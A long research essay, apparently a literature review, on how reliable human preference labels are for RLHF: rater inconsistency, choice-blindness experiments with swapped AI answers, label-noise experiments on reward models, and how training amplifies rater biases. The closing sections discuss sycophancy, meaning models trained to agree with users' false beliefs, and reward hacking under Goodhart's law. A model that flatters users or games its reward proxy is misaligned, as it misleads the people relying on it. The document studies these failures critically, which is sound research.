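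Without exact repeats, we also can't tell how much the ratings would have differed if the wording had stayed the same. Suppose each rater has a settled view of a request, and her scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of 15 points. Two of her scores for an identically worded request would then differ by more than 30 points about 16 percent of the time, close to the 16.7 percent in the study. Scatter that large would be a serious weakness in the ratings, but the wording wouldn't have caused it.

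The same scatter could explain ratings that went the wrong way. On the four unequal pairs, 7.9 percent of raters scored the worse request more than 15 points *lower*, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign of non-attitudes. But on three of those pairs, the average difference was only about 6 points. If each rater's true views of the two requests differed by that much, scatter with a standard deviation of 15 points in each rating would lead 16 percent of raters to score the worse request more than 15 points lower, a larger share than was observed on any of the four pairs.

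The researchers also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded requests. The average rating moved by 17.7 points between wordings, but only one of the two shifts was statistically significant. About 13 percent of participants, or two people, moved by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the average can't easily move that far when the other 13 people moved by less than 15 points.

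### Inconsistent raters or lenient ones

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency distorts the final labels. They report that when they removed the less consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of requests. The more consistent raters also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Adding more raters would average out simple noise, but it would not correct a tendency for inconsistent raters to be lenient.

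In this analysis, they measured consistency within groups of requests on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, rather than across repeated or reworded requests. They divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random selections of that person's ratings. A ratio near 0 means that someone rates everything in a theme about the same, and a ratio near 1 means that their ratings vary about as much within a theme as in a random selection.

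People with firm opinions can get very different ratios. Suppose Ruth and Omar each rate five violent requests of increasing severity and five harmless ones. Both give 0 to all the harmless requests. Ruth gives the violent ones 95, 100, 100, 100 and 100, while Omar gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each would repeat these ratings exactly next week. For the violent theme, Ruth's ratio is 0.002 and Omar's is 0.69. Omar counts as much less consistent because he distinguishes degrees of harm, and he is also more lenient. This may explain some of the reported link between inconsistency and leniency.

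The 18.6 percent is uncertain too. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per request and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with draws from all the raters, verdicts flipped for 17 requests when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The paper doesn't explain how it gets 18.6 percent from these counts, but they add up to 28, which would be about that share of 150 requests. If that is the calculation, removing the less consistent raters flipped only 17 verdicts, or 11 percent. A developer who keeps only the stricter half of a group will also flip some verdicts, whether or not the other half is inconsistent.

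### Inattention and better noise models

Inattentive raters could have produced many of these results. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently, and that inconsistency depends on wording and content, which careless clicking wouldn't explain. They also found that age, education, politics and personality hardly predicted a person's ratio, and that the ratio varied more between themes than between people.

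This is a good argument against blaming a few bad raters, but a weaker one against blaming ordinary lapses by good raters. An attention check shows that someone was reading at that moment, but a person who reads carefully about a reactor may drag the slider anywhere for "Hi there!", because nothing depends on that rating. Such inattention would vary with content, just as the inconsistencies do.

Others might say that developers already know how to deal with noisy responses, for example by including a separate noise level for each rater or item in a reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that different responses need different treatment. Developers should discard a score that reflects no opinion, but a score that depends on the wording still carries information as long as the wording stays fixed.

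Their answer is persuasive when a wording shifts everyone's ratings in the same direction. If one version of the reactor request raises ratings by 15 points, a noise model would not treat the increase as an error, and somebody has to decide which version to trust. Their answer is less persuasive for greetings. A model that estimated the noise for each item would treat the scores for greetings as mostly noise and give them little weight, as the researchers themselves recommend. They also argue that standard noise models can't handle the bias toward leniency, but that claim rests on the ratio.

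### Scores set against choices

A rater who prefers one answer should also score it higher. Bansal and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of answers. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for each answer and, separately, direct comparisons in which raters could choose "equal". After combining three people's judgments for each method, they found that the two methods gave different results on almost 60 percent of pairs. The text of the paper gives 58 percent for people and 59.4 percent for GPT-3.5, but its tables swap these figures.

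| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first answer better | Comparison: second answer better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First answer scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second answer scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Most of the inconsistency involves ties. On 45.0 percent of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. Both methods produced a winner on 41.5 percent of pairs, and the winners differed on 34 percent of those, or 14.2 percent of all pairs.

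Giving two answers equal scores hardly contradicts preferring one of them in a direct comparison. A seven-point scale is coarse, and these raters mainly used the top of it, scoring about 80 percent of answers above 4 and giving many a 7. Someone who thinks two answers both deserve a 7 can still like one better. This could explain much of the 27.5 percent of pairs that had equal scores but a winner in the comparison.

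Thirteen people gave the scores and a different thirteen made the comparisons, so the opposite winners may only mean that the two groups disagreed. They don't show that anyone contradicted themselves. As a rough benchmark, one person's comparison in the study agreed with the majority of three others 62.7 percent of the time, with half credit when only one side was a tie. By the same rule, the scores and comparisons in the table agree on 40.6 + 22.5 = 63.1 percent. Changing both the people and the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the people alone. The format may still have some effect, since two group verdicts should match more often than a group verdict and a single person's.

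The researchers also tried a third method, in which people saw both answers together and scored each from 1 to 7. The results differed from the separate scores on 58 percent of pairs. The researchers suggest that people focus on different qualities when they see answers side by side. But the rate stays near 58 percent whichever methods they compare, so it could also be the ordinary level of disagreement between groups. A second group using the original method would have settled the question.

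If raters construct their judgments, changing the format should push them in a predictable direction. The evidence conflicts. According to the paper's summary, people scored denser answers higher but favored accuracy when comparing. In the paper's detailed example, though, raters preferred the dense answer when comparing and marked it down when scoring. The inconsistent pairs also tended to have closer scores than the consistent ones, as we would expect if many raters were nearly indifferent.

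The GPT-3.5 comparison is cleaner because one model gave both sets of judgments, at a setting that keeps its answers nearly the same from run to run. When it picked a winner in both formats, it reversed its choice 38 percent of the time. The format clearly affected GPT-3.5's choices, but we can't infer from this how often a person would reverse theirs. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students each worked in both formats, so a design like theirs is better for measuring that.

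Whether people score or compare answers can still affect which model looks best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts. When people compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the system trained on comparisons won 45.1 percent of the time and the one trained on scores won 39.2 percent. When people scored the answers instead, the system trained on scores led by 0.7 points.

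### Fatigue and other changes in the rater

People also judge differently when they are tired, upset or bored. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use the term "rater state" for a person's mood, attention and emotional control while working. They suggest that long exposure to stressful conditions may change what raters reward. For example, the strain of labeling violent material in the morning may affect how someone compares chatbot answers for the same vendor that afternoon.

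So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no measurements of their own. They say most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and less from preference comparisons.

They do explain when such effects would matter. In their version of the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer's value depends on the rater's state, and a reward model learns from the average over all the states in the data. If raters' states vary independently around a normal condition, the effects behave like ordinary noise and average out as labels accumulate. If many raters work in the same poor conditions, the average shifts, and more labels won't correct it.

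Suppose rested raters pick the short, accurate leap-year answer 80 percent of the time and tired raters pick it 40 percent of the time. If half the judgments come from tired raters, the short answer will win 60 percent of the votes, no matter how many a developer collects. Two different raters will agree 52 percent of the time.

Repeats can make the effect of tiredness look like a difference in taste. A rater who judges the pair twice in one sitting is rested both times or tired both times, and she will agree with herself 60 percent of the time on average. Under the repeat identity, the eight-point gap would count as lasting differences between raters, although all raters in this example are alike. A developer could detect the change by spreading repeats over different times of day, because a rater who is rested for one judgment and tired for the other will agree with herself only 44 percent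 of the time.

According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets often record when each judgment was made, less reliably record who made it, and usually omit the rater's workload and breaks. If a dataset includes both times and rater identities, a developer could check whether raters pick the longer answer more often toward the end of a long session.

### What an exact repeat can't reveal

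If the heading on the long leap-year answer swayed Omar the first time, it will probably sway him again when a developer shows him the same pair. An exact repeat tests only for influences that change between the two occasions, such as his mood or what he has just been reading.

To find out whether a cue drove the judgment, a developer has to change the cue and keep the content the same. Suppose one rater judges by content and another by which answer has a heading. Each makes the same choice on 90 percent of exact repeats, so they look equally reliable. If the developer moves the heading to the other answer, the first rater still picks the same content 90 percent of the time, but the second picks it only 10 percent of the time.

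Studies that repeat a question with new wording or a different scale also need exact repeats for comparison, as the PluriHarms data illustrate. If raters change 30 percent of their choices when the question is repeated exactly, a 30 percent change after a rewording is no evidence that the wording matters. The effect of an alteration is the amount by which agreement falls below the level for exact repeats.

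Such tests can be inexpensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5 percent of 10,000 judgments adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that is too few to measure one person's consistency. If a rater's true rate of giving the same answer is 70 percent, 20 repeats give a margin of error of about 20 points. A developer would do better to pool the repeats from all raters. If half of the 500 repeats in the example were exact and half had an altered cue, the difference between the two rates would have a margin of error of about eight points, small enough to detect a cue that often determines the choice.

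## Raters who defend a choice they did not make

Suppose Omar picks the long leap-year answer, and the next page shows him the short one and asks why he chose it. He could object, or write that he liked how quickly it got to the point. Psychologists have published experiments like this since 2005, and one in 2026 tested people comparing AI answers. Most of the time, they explained choices they had not made. This may mean that raters construct their preferences, but people could also miss a swap for several other reasons.

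### Swapped photographs

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

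People noticed 46 of 354 swaps at once, or 13 percent. Including what they said in later interviews, they caught at most 26 percent. They caught slightly more when they had more time, but no more when the two faces were very different than when they were similar. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness."

People explained the swapped choices with as much detail, emotion and confidence as their real ones. Some reasons fitted only the face in the photograph they were holding, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blond woman. Others fitted only the face they had chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Of those who missed every swap, 84 percent believed they would notice if someone tried such a trick on them.

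The effect extends beyond faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, asked supermarket shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents before the shoppers sampled their choice again. They detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

### Swapped AI answers

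For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu adapted the experiment to preference comparisons. His participants were the 50 people from Prolific who rejudged pairs from Anthropic's data. After 10 of each person's 20 choices, the website paused for 0.8 seconds, then showed a single answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. Six of these ten pages showed the answer the person had selected, and the other four showed the one they had rejected. The pages didn't label the answer "A" or "B" or show the two answers side by side, so people could catch a swap only by remembering what they had read.

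The 50 raters reported 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 percent. Eleven raters made all of those reports. The other 39 reported none, but nine of them described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end.

AI models then sorted the justifications by which answer they referred to.

| Justification | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the swap | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
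| Fits the original choice | 69 | 34.5% | Praises details about Columbus's plans that only the original answer gave |
| Fits the swapped answer | 42 | 21% | Praises a list of steps that only the swapped answer contained |
| Fits neither in particular | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

The sorting is less certain than the number of reported swaps. A second round of AI models reviewed the justifications matched to the swapped answer and reclassified 13, but did not review the other groups. No models sorted the 300 justifications for genuine choices, which would have shown how often they matched a justification to the wrong answer.

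In the paper's main example, the question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The participant chose an answer explaining that Venus shines like a bright star in the morning sky, that people associated it with the Devil, and that this association may have passed to Lucifer. The next page showed the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised its "specific and accurate information" and cited the line about brightness.

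Wu points out that this justification comes entirely from the swapped answer, and that it praises the accuracy of an answer containing factual errors. The comparison with the moon and the sun certainly does come from the swapped answer. But both answers describe a bright object in the sky, so the participant may have liked the first one for its astronomy and then recognized the same point in the second. The cited fact is also true of Venus, which the Romans called Lucifer when it appeared in the morning. The swapped answer's bigger weakness is that it never mentions the Devil. Someone who had chosen the first answer for explaining that connection, and remembered doing so, would probably have noticed the omission.

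### From a missed swap to a constructed preference

If Omar chose the long answer because he values detail, the short answer shouldn't satisfy him. If he defends the short one just as readily, using whatever merits he finds on the page, he may have chosen the long one in the same way. Wu similarly argues that in RLHF generally, the way developers ask for preferences shapes them, and that raters can't detect this.

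But a rater who forgets a choice may still have had a standard for making it. Ruth may always put accuracy first and still forget which of two unfamiliar texts she chose a moment ago, especially after a dozen other pairs. Some of the texts may also have been hard to tell apart, since a pair could qualify if little more than a tenth of its characters differed.

Ruth could apply her standard to the swapped answer and still be counted as having missed the swap. If the page showed her the long leap-year answer, she might write that its date for the papal reform is wrong. That criticism alone wouldn't count as detecting the swap, because the study required the person to say that the answer wasn't the one they had selected.

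Asking people to justify a choice also encourages them to praise the answer on the screen, because most people will look for an answer's good points when asked why it is better and shown no other. The short leap-year answer is clear and brief, and Omar can honestly say so even though he prefers the long one.

He may also have been nearly indifferent between the two answers, and so had little reason to object to the swap. People are more likely to report a swap when they feel confident about their choice, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). The paper also cites a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85 percent of swaps. If raters mainly miss swaps on close pairs, a high overall rate of missed swaps doesn't show that they construct their judgments on the spot when they clearly prefer one answer.

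### Noticing a swap and saying nothing

Grassi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people notice swaps without reporting them. They had 64 people choose between pairs of pictures on a computer, and swapped eight of each person's choices. One experiment used color photographs, with 41 people, and the other used black-and-white faces, with 23. In both, people reported between 55 and 60 percent of the swaps. Afterwards, the participants looked through all the pairs and tried to pick out the swapped ones. They identified 83 percent of the unreported swaps of photographs and 29 percent of those of faces, or about two thirds overall.

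When Grassi and colleagues asked people why they had not reported the swaps, many said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment. One participant said "Huh? I did not choose that" when the wrong picture appeared, then gave reasons for choosing it. People's pupils also widened more at swapped pictures than at genuine ones, even when they did not report the swap. The researchers interpret this as surprise.

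A person who identifies a swap afterwards may not have noticed it at the time. She might remember explaining one picture, see that she prefers the other, and infer that someone had switched them. But she could infer this only if her preference had lasted, which would also count against the idea that she never had one.

Others report that people do fail to notice. In a 2008 experiment, Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom tested people's memory afterwards and found that they often remembered the swapped picture as their own choice. Johansson also told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the 2005 experiment ruled out a fear of speaking up. Silence and forgetting probably both contribute, in proportions that depend on the material. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* argues in its title that forgetting alone isn't enough. Someone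 who only vaguely remembers her choice still has to trust what the experimenter says or the screen shows.

In the experiment closest to Wu's, 32 people chose between faces on a computer and typed explanations for their choices. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that they flagged 16.9 percent of swaps at the time. By the end, 75 percent of the participants had described the swaps, either at the time or when asked whether they had noticed any problems. In Wu's experiment, only 40 percent showed any awareness by the end, so the two-thirds estimate from Grassi and colleagues may be too high for AI answers. Wu's participants may also have stayed quiet because they needed an approval rating of at least 95 percent to take part, and a rater who thinks she clicked the wrong answer may not want to draw attention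 to it.

Wu replies that silent awareness makes no practical difference, because developers collect choices, not pupil measurements, and a rater who doesn't object leaves the wrong label in the data. That would be true if a developer's software reversed the choice, but ordinary preference collection doesn't swap answers, and Wu's participants had made their real choices before the swap. The 91 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how many preference labels are wrong. A separate experiment in the paper doesn't measure this either, because it reversed labels on purpose to see how reward models would respond.

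The result suggests that if a software fault recorded the opposite of what raters chose, showing them the recorded answers and asking them to explain those answers would expose few of the errors.

### Would people make the same choice again?

Wu left whether people would repeat their original choices to future work, but psychologists have tested this with faces. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues had 40 people explain and rate six of their choices, three of which the experimenter had swapped. Later in the session, the participants chose between the same pairs again.

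| First choice | Picked the same face again |
|---|---|
| Not swapped | 93.3% |
| Swapped, all cases | 56.6% |
| Swapped and detected | 82.5% |
| Swapped and not detected | 43.8% |

The people in the top row missed about two thirds of the swaps, but they repeated 93 percent of their unswapped choices, so their preferences were steady when nobody interfered. A missed swap is therefore poor evidence that the original choice would have changed anyway.

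The drop to 56.6 percent supports the constructed view. The researchers chose at random which pairs to swap, so the swaps probably caused the drop. The gap between detected and undetected swaps is harder to interpret, since people with weak preferences may be more likely both to miss a swap and to change their minds. At the end of the session, people saw each face alone and gave higher ratings to the faces they had first rejected, so they weren't just repeating what they thought they had chosen. They seem to have used their supposed choice as evidence of what they liked.

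But explaining a choice can also strengthen it. Taya and colleagues measured, in standard deviations of each person's ratings, how much higher people rated the face they had originally chosen than the one they had rejected. On the day of the experiment, the gap was 0.68 when people had only chosen, 0.91 when they had also explained a genuine choice, and 0.38 when they had been asked to explain a swapped one. Some of the 93.3 percent consistency may therefore come from people having explained their choices.

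About two weeks later, the three gaps were 0.54, 0.58 and 0.55. The effects of the swap and of the explanation had both disappeared, and people still favored the faces they had originally chosen. Only 25 people returned, so a small lasting effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result suggests that a swap can temporarily change what people say they like without replacing their original preference.

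Choices between AI answers may be less steady than choices between faces. People can judge a face at a glance, while a rater has to read two texts and decide which of their qualities matter. When people in the small study of personalized answers repeated their choices after three days, they made the same choice only 68 percent of the time.

### What a follow-up would need

Wu's design would need only one major addition, a second round in which each person compares the same 20 pairs with the positions shuffled. Each person would then have four swapped choices, six genuine choices they had explained, and ten genuine choices they had not explained. The design needs the unexplained choices because explaining a choice can strengthen it.

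| Repeat rate, genuine choices | Repeat rate, swapped choices | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Raters kept their preference and only accepted the wrong page |
| High | Low | Raters were steady until they defended the other answer |
| Low | About equally low | Raters were unsteady to begin with, and the swap changed little |

With 50 raters, the difference between the swapped choices and the genuine choices they had explained would have a margin of error of about eight points, or somewhat more if some raters are much steadier than others. That would be small enough to detect an effect like the one for faces. Some raters should do the second round after a week or two, to see whether any effect fades.

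Raters should also say how strongly they prefer one answer over the other before they see the justification page, with a tie as an option. Otherwise, we couldn't tell whether a swap had changed a rater's preference or the rater had hardly had one. A button on every justification page for reporting that the answer shown isn't the one they chose would make objecting as easy as staying silent. Some pairs should also contain a clear error in one answer, to test whether raters defend an answer that breaks a standard they normally apply.

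### Reasons as evidence about preferences

Choice blindness casts more doubt on the reasons people give than on their choices. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present it as a way to continue the work of the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who questioned in 1977 whether people can report what causes their judgments. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, people chose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position, and they cited supposed differences between the stockings as their reasons.

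Raters may be just as unaware of what sways them. If a heading makes Omar choose the long leap-year answer, he may explain his choice by praising the section on Julius Caesar. His explanation would be sincere, and the section may be good, but neither shows that the section decided his choice. This possibility also weakens studies that rely on raters' explanations, such as the one by Yeh and colleagues, because some raters may have thought of their criteria only when asked to explain their choices.

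The explanations still contain some information. Of the 111 justifications in Wu's experiment that didn't report a swap but were specific enough to match to one answer, 69 fitted the original choice. If the sorting is right, most of these people were describing an answer that was no longer in front of them, so they had retained something of their first judgment. But without a swap, a developer can't tell an explanation based on the original judgment from one that a rater made up afterwards. In Wu's experiment, the two kinds didn't differ in length or writing time.

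## What reward models learn from disputed labels, and what they can get wrong

Most preference datasets don't include raters' explanations for their choices. A reward model learns only from which answer each rater picked, so a mistaken choice, a choice that reflects a lasting taste and a choice swayed by a heading all train it in the same way.

### One score gap for three kinds of disagreement

Suppose 84 of 100 raters pick the long leap-year answer and 16 pick the short one. If *P* is the probability that the reward model gives to a win for the long answer, training minimizes the average penalty

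−0.84 log *P* − 0.16 log(1 − *P*).

The penalty is lowest when *P* is 0.84. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the long answer's score is then higher by ln(0.84/0.16), or about 1.66.

The reward model learns a gap of 1.66 in favor of the long answer whatever the reason 16 raters chose the short one. They may have made a mistake, they may always prefer short answers, or they may have been thinking about the date while the heading swayed the other 84. If they made a mistake, the model has learned a sensible lesson, because everyone shares a standard by which the long answer is better. If they always prefer short answers, about one person in six will keep getting answers she dislikes. If the heading swayed the 84, a different layout might have produced a gap in the other direction.

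Developers who collect several labels per pair often reduce them to a majority vote, which hides more of the disagreement. A majority of three of these raters would pick the long answer 93 percent of the time, and the reward gap would grow to 2.6 even though no rater's preference had changed.

### Contested pairs that look settled

A reward model could still score two answers closer together when raters disagreed about them than when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training 8-billion-parameter reward models based on Llama 3 on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with majority labels and once with every rater's label. They then tested the models on at least 500 new pairs from each dataset. The table shows the average probability each model assigned to its higher-scored answer winning, where 50 percent would be a tie.

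| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most raters called a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Raters diverged | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was as confident about pairs that raters openly disagreed on as about pairs they agreed on. Training on every label lowered confidence on both by about the same amount. Some groups contain only about 70 pairs, so a difference of a point or two means little, but confidence should have differed by much more than that between agreement and open disagreement. The models did better on ties, so they seem to detect answers of similar quality more easily than answers that divide people. One likely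 reason is that raters on average prefer features such as length and lists, so these features raise an answer's score even where many raters dislike them.

To capture disagreement, Zhang and colleagues trained another model to predict a mean score and a spread for each answer. The difference between two answers' scores therefore also has a spread, and a difference within half a point of zero counts as a tie. Suppose the long leap-year answer leads by half a point on average. If the spread of the difference (its standard deviation) is 0.5, the model predicts that 50 percent of raters will prefer the long answer, 48 percent will call a tie and 2 percent will prefer the short one. With a spread of 2, it predicts 50, 19 and 31 percent, so the same average lead can come from raters who are largely indifferent or from raters who are divided.

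The researchers scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen uncontested one. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels scored 0.46 and the model with spreads scored 0.62, though both predicted which answer raters picked about 66 percent of the time. On HelpSteer2, the model with spreads scored 0.58, and another model that predicted the full distribution of raters' marks scored 0.65.

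A score of 0.62 still means ranking the two pairs in the wrong order nearly four times in ten. Without repeated judgments from the same raters, a wide spread could reflect either lasting differences between groups of raters or momentary noise. A developer could therefore use the spread to decide which pairs to show raters again, but not to justify personalizing the model.

AI judges may not expose the problem. In the same study, an AI judge picked a winner in 74 percent of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73 percent of its agreed ones. The researchers also found 21 prompts in a public benchmark where the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's AI judge favored complying every time. A developer who prefers caution on such prompts would lose points.

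### Reversing labels on purpose

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu tested how many training labels can be wrong before the errors show in a reward model's accuracy. Wu took 160,800 training pairs from Anthropic's data and reversed between 10 and 50 percent of the labels at random. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on the altered pairs, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

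The reward margin is the average amount by which a model scores the preferred answer above the other. It fell by half when 16 percent of the labels were wrong for the smaller model, and when 33 percent were wrong for the larger one, but accuracy hardly changed. The leap-year pair helps explain why. In the table, the middle columns show calculated values for a pair that starts with 84 percent of picks for the long answer, and the last column shows Wu's result for the smaller model.

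| Labels reversed | Picks for the long answer | Score gap | Accuracy lost, Wu's smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 1.66 | – |
| 10% | 77% | 1.22 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 70% | 0.87 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 64% | 0.56 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

Random reversals shrink the gap, but the long answer stays ahead until half the labels are wrong. Accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead, so it doesn't reflect most of the damage. Shen and colleagues had found the same in 2024 with models of up to 7 billion parameters, which kept between 79 and 95 percent of their accuracy with 30 percent of labels reversed. On one dataset, the noise made the models' predicted probabilities more reliable, presumably because the models had been overconfident.

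With 10 percent of labels reversed, Wu's smaller model lost only 0.9 points of accuracy but changed its pick on 11 percent of test pairs. About 6 percent must have gone from right to wrong and 5 percent from wrong to right. Some of these changes might have happened anyway, since retraining on the original labels can also change the model's pick when two responses have similar scores.

Wu also varied which 30 percent of the labels were reversed. The smaller model changed its pick on 40 percent of test pairs when the reversed labels were on the closest pairs, 23 percent when they were on the clearest pairs, and 20 percent when they were chosen at random. Wu suggests that close pairs supply much of what a reward model learns. The training formula partly supports this, because it weights each label by one minus the probability the model already gives to the labeled answer. A correct label has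 a weight of 0.5 on an even pair and 0.05 on a pair that the model already predicts at 95 percent. But a reversed label on that second pair would have a weight of 0.95 in the wrong direction, so reversing clear pairs should do more harm, and the result needs another explanation.

Real raters would rarely get every close pair backwards. Indifferent raters who pick at random would reverse about half of them, so the 40 percent figure probably overstates the harm from indifference. A shared cue could bring the harm closer to that figure by pushing most close pairs in the same direction.

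Reversing 30 percent of the labels also raised the correlation between an answer's length and its score from 0.16 to 0.29. With half the labels reversed, which leaves no information in them, the correlation was 0.15. The paper's main text reports a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, but the 0.39 is a rank correlation from the half-reversed condition. It does show that the model still tended to rank longer answers higher. Random labels can't teach a preference for length, so the tendency probably came from the model's starting state.

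These reversals were added to whatever noise the data already contained. Wu estimates that noise at 10 to 15 percent, based on the 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and raters. But if the two groups make errors independently and at the same rate, 63 percent agreement implies an error rate of about 24 percent for each. Some of the disagreement may instead reflect differences in taste, which shouldn't be counted as noise.

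In a last test, a language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The reward model trained on the original labels then graded the selections. The grade rose by 0.335 when the selecting model was trained with the labels intact, and by almost nothing when half of them were reversed. Wu points out that even the most corrupted reward models gave their selections higher scores as they chose from more answers. But this would happen with any scoring rule, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. The grader also learned from the same raters as the other models, so its grades can reveal the effect of labels that Wu reversed but not of a mistake that most of the raters made.

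### Errors that more labels don't remove

Extra labels average out random slips but not a bias that raters share, as the example of tired raters showed. Suppose raters compare an accurate answer with a more confident one that contains a false date, and would pick the accurate one 70 percent of the time if they had time to check. If random slips reverse a fifth of their picks, the accurate answer still wins 62 percent of the time. If the confident tone hides the error from many of them, the accurate answer may win only 40 percent of the time. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about three points, so a developer could be sure of the wrong order.

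The bias remains even if each of the 1,000 comparisons uses a different pair, because a reward model learns from what similar pairs have in common. Raters' random mistakes largely cancel out across pairs, but a shared preference for confident answers shifts the labels in the same direction every time. The model therefore learns to treat confidence as a sign of quality, even on questions that no rater saw.

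Training on the reward model's scores can then exaggerate the effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard result about training that raises scores while keeping the language model close to its starting point. An answer's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(*β* × score),

where a larger *β* means stronger training. Suppose the model starts by writing confident and hedged answers equally often, and 60 percent of raters pick the confident one. When *β* is 1, the trained model writes confident answers 60 percent of the time, the same as the raters' split. When *β* is 5 the share rises to 88 percent, and when *β* is 10 it rises to 98 percent. A modest tilt among raters becomes a nearly universal habit in the model.

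Shapira and colleagues mainly study sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. They prove that a bias toward agreement remains even with unlimited comparisons if the log-odds favor the agreeing answer on average. Raters can prefer that answer on most pairs without meeting this condition. For example, if they favor it 55 to 45 on nine pairs but reject it 95 to 5 on a tenth, the average log-odds favor the correction. A few strong preferences for correction can therefore outweigh many slight preferences for agreement.

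Shapira and colleagues also had public reward models score answers to prompts that contained a false belief. Each prompt had 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, so the models favored the correcting answers on most. The scores alone can't show that raters caused the failures. They conjecture that the bias is worse when raters judge replies to their own questions, as Anthropic's did, because a rater may share the misconception in her own question.

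According to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), no amount of preference data can remove the bias toward agreement, because the bias comes from the kind of signal that preferences provide. This is true if the additional labels are collected in the same way. But a rater who reads a note with the correct date before choosing provides a different kind of signal and may choose differently.

### Goodhart's law and two ways to miss

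Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If a school rewards teachers for test scores, they may teach only what is on the test, and the scores then reveal less about what students know. In RLHF, the measure is the reward model's score. *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as predicting that optimizing an imperfect measure past some critical point worsens performance on the true objective. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the law is a warning and not a theorem about every reward model.

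Sometimes a reward model misses what raters want, whether their picks came from settled tastes or passing cues. Suppose raters have only compared answers of 100 and 400 words and usually picked the longer one. Training with this reward model may then produce 3,000-word answers that score very highly but that nobody would pick. In either case, raters can expose this failure by looking at the new answers.

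The harder case is a model whose long, confident answers raters keep picking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines the gap between a proxy and its target as a "true, unobserved objective capturing what developers actually want" minus the proxy reward. This definition makes sense only if such an objective exists. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) similarly separates an answer's true acceptability from a spurious feature that raters happen to reward, but if raters constructed a judgment on the spot, it is unclear which part of it was spurious.

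Researchers often avoid the question of what the target should be by choosing one themselves. In a study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the "gold standard" was itself a reward model. Such experiments can show how far training drifts from a standard that researchers have already chosen.

If raters were indifferent between two answers, little is lost at first, since they would have been content with either. But people who don't mind whether an answer has 100 words or 120 may strongly dislike one with 1,000. If they happen to pick the longer answer when they don't care, strong training can make the model's answers much longer than the ones they were indifferent between.

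If raters have lasting differences, there is more than one objective to learn, and the reward model misses some of those differences. When raters split 60–40, the answers can end up suiting the larger group 98 percent of the time. Pooling the groups can even rank first an answer that most raters would reject.

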